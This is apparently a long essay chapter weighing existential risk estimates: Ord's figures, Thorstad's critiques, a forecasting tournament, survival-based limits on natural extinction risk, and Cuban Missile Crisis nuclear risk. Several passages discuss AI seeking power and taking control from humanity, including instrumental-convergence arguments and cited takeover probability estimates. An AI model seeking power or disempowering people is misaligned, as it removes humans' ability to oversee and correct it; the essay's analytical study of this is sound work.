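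Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord's largest estimate, for AI, is mainly about humanity losing control of its future, and AI systems could take control without killing everyone. So the difficulty of killing everyone is a much weaker reason to doubt high estimates for AI than to doubt those for pandemics. It is a strong reason for pandemics because one that left survivors would be an existential catastrophe only if it caused a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

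### Estimates without a record

Thorstad believes the risk is much lower than his working figure. In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) examines well-known estimates for climate change, AI and biological risks, and argues that their authors haven't supported them.

In one post, Thorstad examines Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics. Ord describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. One weapons expert concluded, from the limited evidence available, that after 20 years it hadn't produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a single battle. Thorstad also cites a thousand-page report for the US government on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, in which the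 worst outcome modelled was 80 million deaths, about 1 percent of the world's population.

Thorstad also disputes the evidence about motive. Ord's best example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, but Thorstad says the cult had no such aim. It also tried and failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. And a group's wish to kill everyone is not evidence that biotechnology will give it the means.

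These are good reasons to think that Ord hasn't justified 1 in 30, but they don't establish the right number. Thorstad thinks most events have perhaps a 1 in 10 billion chance or less of causing an existential catastrophe, and he wants strong evidence before he moves far from that. Someone less sure of that starting point could find the same evidence compatible with a risk of 1 in 100. One reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet.

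Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates as high as Ord's. His support for this is thin, consisting largely of work by a few groups of researchers, including an expert panel that a member of one of those groups convened. These sources show that serious specialists doubt the high figures, but not how most specialists see them.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might seek it and could end up taking it from humanity. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but replies that money is useful to him too, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI threatens humanity's future, one would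 have to show that AI systems are likely to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a simple model, most possible ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open over being shut down. Thorstad objects that developers don't pick an AI system's values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her.

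Thorstad is less convincing on how current systems behave. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it would do when pursuing a goal. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments that AI will seek power on a catastrophic scale don't succeed. That leaves the probability open, as does his criticism of Ord on pandemics.

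Estimates vary enormously because there is so little evidence to constrain them. In a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the typical answer for the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. For AI alone, Hadshar lists Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent for existential catastrophe by 2070 and James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

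The most careful attempt to improve on individual guesses is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two, mostly in politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate.

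*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's results to estimate biological risks and describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the groups so that the two sides could debate, and asked everyone to forecast again.

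The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others to forecast better. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. The idea is that people who predict those answers well may also judge the question itself well, but nobody knows whether that holds over such long periods.

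The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and Hadshar gives the AI results. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
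| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figures come from specialists in the relevant field. The two sides disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when they won't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

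Some participants had simpler explanations. They had to argue in slow comment threads with people they mostly knew only by username, and many gave up. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't a neutral sample either, which may have pushed their median up. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, which seems to favour the superforecasters. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may just reflect familiarity.

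Estimates of tiny probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who had to answer in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who had to answer in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about such questions. Even so, the exact figures deserve little weight.

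### Why the extinction figures don't contradict Ord directly

The superforecasters' 1 percent and Ord's 1 in 6 are estimates of different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Ord's is about 17 times too high. The tournament's figure is the probability that the population falls below 5,000 by 2100. Ord's is the probability that humanity's potential is destroyed in the hundred years from 2020, and it includes disasters that leave many people alive.

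We also can't assume that the superforecasters would put existential catastrophe between their 1 percent for extinction and their 9 percent for catastrophe. Most events that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the survivors able to recover. A permanent dictatorship or a bloodless takeover by AI could be an existential catastrophe without counting as either extinction or a catastrophe in the tournament.

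Still, different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction if people built artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour. Their median was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Ord's closest estimate is a 20 percent chance that people lose control to AI more intelligent than they are. For the two estimates to agree, the superforecasters would have to think that AI is much more likely to take control and leave people alive than to kill them. The organisers didn't ask them about that.

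### AI has moved faster than the forecasters expected

By 2025, some of the tournament's short-range questions could be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of them. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

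According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters also underestimated progress by the widest margin in an earlier contest that began in 2021. Machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts by the contest's second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the scoring doesn't support the conclusion that the experts were right about extinction too. Both expected too much progress in some climate technologies, and the experts were further off on the two the institute highlights, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly.

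The errors on AI matter because some forecasters' low estimates of risk rested partly on the view that advanced AI might not arrive in time. The superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9 percent. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimates of risk, though their own answers suggest the increase would be limited. The 78 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent overall, and at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The second figure is more than four times the first but still far below Ord's figure for losing control.

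Some more recent judgements are much higher. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed a standard method for training AI from human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10 percent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he also estimated a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate can be higher than the one for a takeover because it concerns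 what AI could do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was more reassuring in its October 2026 review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. But it thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it said the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

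Christiano's figures are also personal judgements, so Thorstad could make the same complaint about them as about Ord's. METR's review is harder for supporters of the low-risk view to dismiss, even though METR agreed that the risk was low. If people are safe because today's models have limited ability, a low estimate for those models is weak evidence about the models of 2030, especially since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves.

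One could also argue that nobody should be confident that the risk is low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* deliberately argues only that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't show that the risk is unsustainable. The tournament's superforecasters also wanted precautions, despite their low estimates for AI. They gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

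### If the risk is low, nothing has to end soon

If human-made risk has never reached an unsustainable level, humanity doesn't have to choose between safety and destruction in the next few centuries. Humanity could still be the greatest threat to itself, as the superforecasters' estimates imply. They put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 percent, more than 200 times their figure for natural causes.

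If a 1 percent risk of extinction recurred every 78 years, the period from the tournament to 2100, humanity's chance of survival would halve about every 5,400 years. At the experts' 6 percent, it would halve about every 870 years, which is more than twice as long as at Ord's 1 in 6 per century but still short compared with humanity's past. The 1 and 6 percent figures cover only extinction, so including other existential catastrophes would shorten both spans.

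Even the superforecasters' rate is too high for humanity to last another 3,000 centuries. A constant risk would have to be closer to 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 74 percent chance of surviving that long. So someone who trusts the superforecasters can reject Ord's claim that the danger must end within a few centuries, but should still expect that it has to fall eventually.

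The superforecasters also expected the rate to rise. They put extinction from AI at 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100, so more than nine-tenths of the AI extinction risk they saw this century comes after 2050. Someone who agrees with them about the present could therefore still think that the risk will reach an unsustainable level.

AI could also overturn the low-risk view by itself, even if the risks from pandemics and nuclear war are small. If Christiano's 10 percent chance of an AI takeover in the coming year recurred every year, the chance of avoiding one would halve about every 6.6 years. Nobody could expect to avoid a takeover for centuries at that rate.

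## Whether natural risk is as low as the comparison needs

Ord claims that humanity has been its own greatest threat since 1945. To support this, he compares his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 per century, with his estimate for all natural causes, 1 in 10,000. The nuclear figure is a personal judgement, but the natural figure has better support because humanity has a long record of surviving natural hazards.

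Ord argues in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that natural risk can't be as high as 1 percent per century, because humanity would then have had only a tiny chance (about 1 in 540 million) of surviving the last 2,000 centuries. But 1 percent is ten times the nuclear figure, so Ord needs a much lower limit on natural risk to show that nuclear war is the greater danger.

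### A limit from survival alone

The year before his book came out, Ord and two Oxford colleagues used humanity's survival to set an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*). They had no human extinctions to count. Survival is also evidence about undiscovered hazards, which they would have missed by adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards.

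They assume that the chance of extinction is the same every year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. If the yearly rate is m, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−mt)

They calculate this for many values of m and compare each result with the result for a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived. They rule out a higher rate with near certainty if it makes survival a million times less likely, and with modest confidence if it makes survival ten times less likely.

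The oldest modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. Since e^(−13.8) is about one in a million, the stricter test rules out any rate above 13.8 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. The looser test uses e^(−2.3), which is about one in ten, and gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. If the record goes back 2 million years, to the origin of the genus *Homo*, the looser limit is 1 in 870,000 per year.

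These limits are not probabilities. Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who began with strong reasons to expect a high rate might still expect one after seeing the record.

### What the limits mean per century

At rates this small, the risk per century is almost exactly 100 times the risk per year. The last column of the table shows the chance that humanity or its ancestors would have survived that long if natural risk had equalled Ord's nuclear estimate.

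| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit per century, near certainty | Limit per century, modest confidence | Chance of surviving at 1 in 1,000 per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 870 | 14% |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,370 | 4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.3% |
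| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 8,700 | 2 in a billion |

The 200,000-year record can't show that nuclear war is a greater danger than nature, because both of the upper limits it sets on natural risk are higher than 1 in 1,000 per century. If natural risk had been 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity would have had about a 1 in 8 chance of surviving this long.

The short record can also be used to make a best guess rather than set a limit. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a standard rule for events that have never happened, which estimates the chance per period as one divided by three times the number of periods so far. For 200,000 years, this gives about 1 in 6,000 per century. This estimate favours Ord's comparison, but the evidence is weak.

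The 2-million-year record is long enough to put natural risk below 1 in 1,000 per century even on the stricter test. But using it means assuming that earlier members of the genus faced risks similar to ours. The genus also survived even though most of its several species died out, so its survival is weaker evidence that any single species is safe than it appears.

### How long other species lasted

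Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their limits against the fossil record of other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or a chance of about 1 in 5,600 per century. Another estimate, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4, or 1 in 25,000 per century.

Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, seem to have died out faster than most mammals. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, these lifespans imply a risk of about 1 in 8,900 or 1 in 14,000 per century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000.

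These figures support the comparison better than the 200,000-year record does. Even the highest mammal estimate is less than a fifth of Ord's nuclear estimate, so it would still be lower if the nuclear estimate were three times too high, the margin of error he allows. The fossil figures may also overstate the danger to humans, who live almost everywhere and can eat a wide range of foods. Many species died out because their environment gradually changed or other species outcompeted them, and our own ancestors probably drove some hominins to extinction.

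The known hazards are also consistent with a low natural risk. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are far more common, occurring every 17,000 years by one recent estimate, but humans have lived through several. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of such an eruption is about 1 in 200 per century, but that humanity's survival so far suggests it probably wouldn't kill everyone. He therefore puts the existential risk from these eruptions at only about 1 in 10,000.

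### Only survivors can look back

Because an extinct species can't study its past, anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* for disasters that could destroy the Earth. The same problem affects the nuclear record since 1945.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that survivors tend to underestimate such dangers. In a later example that Thomas discusses, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Out of 100 periods, 50 would be quiet, 5 would have an eruption that life survived, and 45 would have a fatal one. Survivors can only have the first two kinds of period in their past, so they would typically find eruptions in about 1 period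 out of 11, although the true rate is 1 in 2.

To see how much this bias could affect their limits, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. They model the time this took in four ways:

- One step happens by chance at a constant rate, as when a lucky mutation makes language possible.
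- One step happens by chance but becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several steps happen by chance, one after another, as people develop tools, culture and language.
- The process takes a fixed time, and chance plays no part.

With one step at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, in a very dangerous world, only a species that developed quickly would survive to study its past. Suppose a species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years but would normally need a million years to develop science. The few that developed it in time would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would see a short history behind them. Human history is long, which is evidence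 that our world was not so dangerous.

The models with a rising rate or several steps usually give similar results. The fixed-time model is different because it makes early success impossible. If development always takes exactly s years, the likelihood becomes

e^(−m(t − s))

If s is 200,000 years, as long as the record, this equals 1 for every value of m. Humans would find a 200,000-year record whether natural risk had been low or high, so the record would no longer put an upper bound on that risk.

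The rising-rate and several-step models can come close to this result, but only with extreme settings. In one version with 16 steps, the chance of developing science within 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody should be that sure early success was impossible. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

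Thomas goes further, arguing that even the fixed-time model leaves the limits intact. In his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take for granted that humans survived long enough to study their past, when that survival is evidence of low risk. Once he includes it, the likelihood is e^(−mt) multiplied by the chance that humans who survived this long would have developed science by now. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate m, so it cancels out when he compares different rates.

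Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history. Her existence never depended on human survival, so she can treat 200,000 years without extinction as ordinary evidence that the risk is low. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, and Thomas thinks the human should reach the same conclusion. He expects disagreement over the underlying question, which is whether people should take their own existence as given before weighing evidence about the past. But Ord's comparison depends on the answer only if human development followed an almost fixed timetable.

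The evidence from other species also largely avoids the problem, since humans could be here to study most extinct mammals however long those mammals had lasted. Most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash when Toba, in what is now Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago, and people in southern Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. This is evidence against the view of some researchers that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity, which would suggest that people survived by luck.

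### Old hazards and a new civilisation

Baum accepts that humanity probably didn't survive for 200,000 years by luck. But he objects that people have changed so much that their ancestors' survival is weak evidence about the danger today. Asteroids hit the Earth about as often as they did 100,000 years ago, but the harm they do also depends on how people live.

A solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, so early humans probably lived through hundreds of them unharmed. A similar storm today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines. Some studies estimate trillions of dollars in losses and a recovery lasting several years. The studies Baum reviews don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but he notes that nobody has examined that question directly.

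His case is stronger for disease. In the distant past, a deadly pathogen might have killed one isolated group and then died out, leaving no trace for archaeologists. Today travellers could carry it around the world. Humanity's long survival therefore doesn't rule out a high risk from natural pandemics now. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, also argues that this risk is more uncertain than earlier studies suggested, partly because it changes over time. But uncertainty alone doesn't make the risk high. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the median estimate in a 2008 conference survey was a 0.05 percent chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. This is five times Ord's estimate for natural pandemics but half his estimate for nuclear war.

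Baum also points out that civilisation could collapse without humanity dying out. Humanity's long survival can't rule out a permanent collapse, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and modern global civilisation is much younger. Even if nature has never caused a worldwide collapse in those 10,000 years, the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use would only put the risk below about 1 in 43 per century, with modest confidence.

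Suppose natural hazards have a 1 percent chance per century of causing a worldwide collapse, and the survivors have a 10 percent chance of never recovering. The existential risk from nature would then be 1 in 1,000 per century, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. Nobody has good evidence for either the 1 percent or the 10 percent. Ord and Bostrom think survivors would very probably recover, while Baum is less optimistic.

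The main reply is that modern life also protects people. Baum agrees that the risk from some hazards may have fallen, because there are more people, living in more places, with better technology. Astronomers, for example, believe they have found all four asteroids over 10 kilometres across whose orbits come near the Earth, and none of the four will hit it in the next hundred years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this makes the risk of such an impact at least a hundred times lower than in an average century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave these protections out of their calculation because they want only an upper limit.

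These protections work better against extinction than against collapse. If power networks failed everywhere, cities might become unlivable, but people who already farm without electricity could carry on. Baum's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the natural risk of permanent collapse is as low as 1 in 10,000 per century, but a weaker reason to doubt the limits on extinction risk, except perhaps for disease. Baum doesn't estimate the total natural risk, and says only that it may be much larger than earlier studies found.

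### Where natural risk ends

In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. If they had responded with nuclear weapons, the war would have had both natural and human causes. Baum has also documented seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the Earth and prompted a military reaction. He suggests it may be better to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risk.

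Snyder-Beattie and colleagues separate the original hazard from what modern conditions add to it. If someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the limits on natural risk would require them to believe that modern conditions had made the disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times. Nearly all the risk would then come from those conditions.

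If we count risk this way, many of Baum's examples belong on the human side of Ord's comparison. A solar storm couldn't start a nuclear war before people had nuclear weapons. But counting this way also makes 1945 a less natural starting point, because power networks and fast worldwide travel developed gradually and began before the atomic bomb.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, suggests that natural and human-made risks could combine. If survivorship bias has hidden how unstable the Earth's climate is, a natural catastrophe might be long overdue, and a small human action could trigger it. This depends on survivorship bias seriously distorting the natural record, and Thomas's argument gives a good reason to doubt that.

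### If natural risk were ten times higher

If Ord's figure for natural risk is ten times too low, the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per century. Nuclear war would then be no more dangerous than nature, so the atomic bomb alone would not have made humanity its own greatest threat. Ord could still point to his estimate of 1 in 100 for the whole twentieth century, which would be ten times the natural risk. But that estimate is also a personal judgement, and it covers more than nuclear war.

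This higher natural risk would hardly change Ord's conclusion about the present century. The correction would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to his total of about 1 in 6, which would still be roughly 170 times the natural risk. Whether the present danger is too high to last depends on his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and a higher natural risk gives no reason to lower them.

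The correction would matter more after the dangerous period ended. If people removed every human-made risk and the natural risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would probably last another 3,000 centuries. At 1 in 1,000 it probably wouldn't, so people would have to protect themselves against natural risks too.

However, natural risk is unlikely to have been that high for most of the past. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the human lineage would have had about a 2 in a billion chance of lasting 2 million years. Most estimates of natural risk based on other species are also far lower. If the risk is that high today, the most likely reason is that modern civilisation has made old hazards more dangerous. Humanity would still be the main source of its own danger, though much of that danger would be unrelated to the atomic bomb.

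## What eight decades with nuclear weapons show about the level of risk

Humanity's long survival puts a fairly tight upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes, but people have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who calculated that limit, warn that no similar guarantee exists for nuclear war.

### What 81 years of survival can prove

Their looser test rules out any rate of extinction at which humanity would have had less than a 10 percent chance of surviving this long. For the period since 1945, the limit is the value of m at which

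e^(−81m) = 0.1

This makes m about 2.8 percent per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 94 percent chance of dying out in any given century, but would still have had a 10 percent chance of reaching 2026. The stricter test rules out only rates above about 17 percent per year. For a record of 200,000 years, the looser test gave a limit of about 1 in 870 per century.

| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 |
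|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 6 | 86% |
| 1 in 2 | 57% |
| 94% | 10% |

Someone who began by thinking risks of 1 in 6 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely should now think the lower figure only slightly more likely, at 54 percent against 46. Survival alone therefore can't settle the dispute between Ord and those who hold the low-risk view.

For nuclear weapons there is other evidence. Historians know a good deal about how close past crises came to war, and scientists have modelled what a war would do to the climate. To use this evidence, it helps to split the risk into two parts:

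existential risk from nuclear war = rate of nuclear war × chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe

Ord complains that people who write about nuclear close calls tend to assume that any nuclear war would end humanity, without examining whether it would.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October. He said the United States would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Americas. Two days later the US Navy began a blockade of the island, and American nuclear forces went to DEFCON 2, the last alert level before nuclear war. According to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have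 launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo, and the Soviet Union about 250.

The crisis was at its worst on Saturday 27 October. Kennedy had agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, US forces would attack Cuba at once. That day a Soviet officer shot one down against Moscow's orders, killing the pilot. Kennedy held off the attack, but secretly told the Soviets that he would order air strikes if they did not agree within 24 hours to remove the missiles, or if another plane was lost. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew that he couldn't stop Cuban gunners from firing at the next flight. On Sunday morning he hurriedly announced that he would remove the missiles.

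Kennedy's advisers didn't know how dangerous an invasion of Cuba would have been. The Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads there, and more than 90 of them were tactical weapons, meant to destroy an invasion fleet. Khrushchev had at first let his commander on the island decide when to use them. He withdrew that permission after Kennedy's speech, but feared that his troops would disobey him. American officials learned about the tactical weapons only in 1992. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman quotes Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, as saying that an invasion force would almost certainly have been attacked with nuclear weapons and that the United States would have had to respond with its own.

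The best-known incident was on B-59, one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba that each carried a nuclear torpedo. In Ord's account, an American warship was dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, the heat was unbearable and some of the crew had fainted. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to fire it on any of the other submarines, but Vasili Arkhipov, who outranked Savitsky in the flotilla, happened to be on board and refused to consent.

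Other accounts differ. The National Security Archive (2022) published an English translation of Arkhipov's only known public statement about that night, along with later testimony. In this version B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on, firing their guns past it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said that Savitsky believed he was under attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but couldn't get down the stairway because a signalling officer was in the way. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

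Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, provided the first published version. In his account, which the National Security Archive has also translated, Savitsky calmed himself down after consulting Arkhipov and another officer. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he never said that Savitsky had tried to use the nuclear torpedo.

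Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the crew of the submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. That seems too high for an order that never got past the stairway. But even if B-59 was never close to firing, an invasion of Cuba could have led to nuclear war in another way.

### How close the crisis came to war

People who took part in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Paul Nitze, who advised his war council, put it at 10 percent the day after the crisis ended, and thought the others on the council would give a higher figure. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) reports that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, estimated the danger at 1 in 100, and that another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said he and his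 colleagues saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

When Kennedy and Nitze estimated the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war, neither knew about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba or what had happened aboard the submarine B-59. Ord thinks their estimates were somewhat too pessimistic given what they knew, but that later discoveries bring his own estimate to roughly the same range, between 10 and 50 percent. Hellman puts the chance at more than 10 percent.

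The lawyer Theodore Voorhees argues for a much lower figure. He says Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid nuclear war, kept tight personal control and were competing to offer each other generous terms by the end. On this view, fear of nuclear war made the crisis end so quickly. In a review of his book, History News Network's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), a historian of the crisis accepts that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war but thinks Voorhees greatly exaggerates how much the leaders could control. Coded messages from the Soviet embassy in Washington went to Moscow by commercial telegram and could take 8 to 12 hours. In Cuba, at least one base commander had moved nuclear warheads to his missile site without Moscow's permission.

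The reviewer's argument is more convincing. Voorhees gives good reasons to think that neither leader would have started a nuclear war on purpose, but the main danger was that soldiers would start one without orders. The officer who shot down the U-2 had already acted on his own. This supports a serious chance of war but doesn't establish how large it was, and Bundy's estimate of 1 percent is hard to refute.

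Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, makes a different criticism, that the Soviet missiles in Cuba weren't worth a crisis. The United States later lived with a much larger Soviet arsenal, which grew from 3,322 warheads in 1962 to about 45,000 by 1986. Kennedy partly agreed, telling his advisers on the first day of secret discussions that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. But because he had promised not to allow them, he thought doing nothing would be riskier than acting. If Stigler is right, much of the danger in 1962 came from a public commitment that Kennedy could have avoided, and leaders can repeat that mistake with arsenals of any size.

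### How often deterrence might fail

One crisis is weak evidence about the risk in an ordinary year. Hellman tries to assess that risk with an engineering method that examines partial failures as well as complete ones. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. By then its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst and punctured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The first two steps had happened on earlier flights, so engineers could have seen the danger before the crash.

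Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divides the path to nuclear war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. He found three possible starting events in 50 years, or 6 percent per year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists them: the American missiles sent to Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Hellman estimated a 33 percent chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, and a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use.

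Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use per year. In 2008, Hellman put the annual chance of full-scale war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent, which implies that the last step, from nuclear use to full-scale war, also has a 10 to 50 percent chance. He regarded his estimate of the risk of war as a lower bound because it covers only crises over Cuba.

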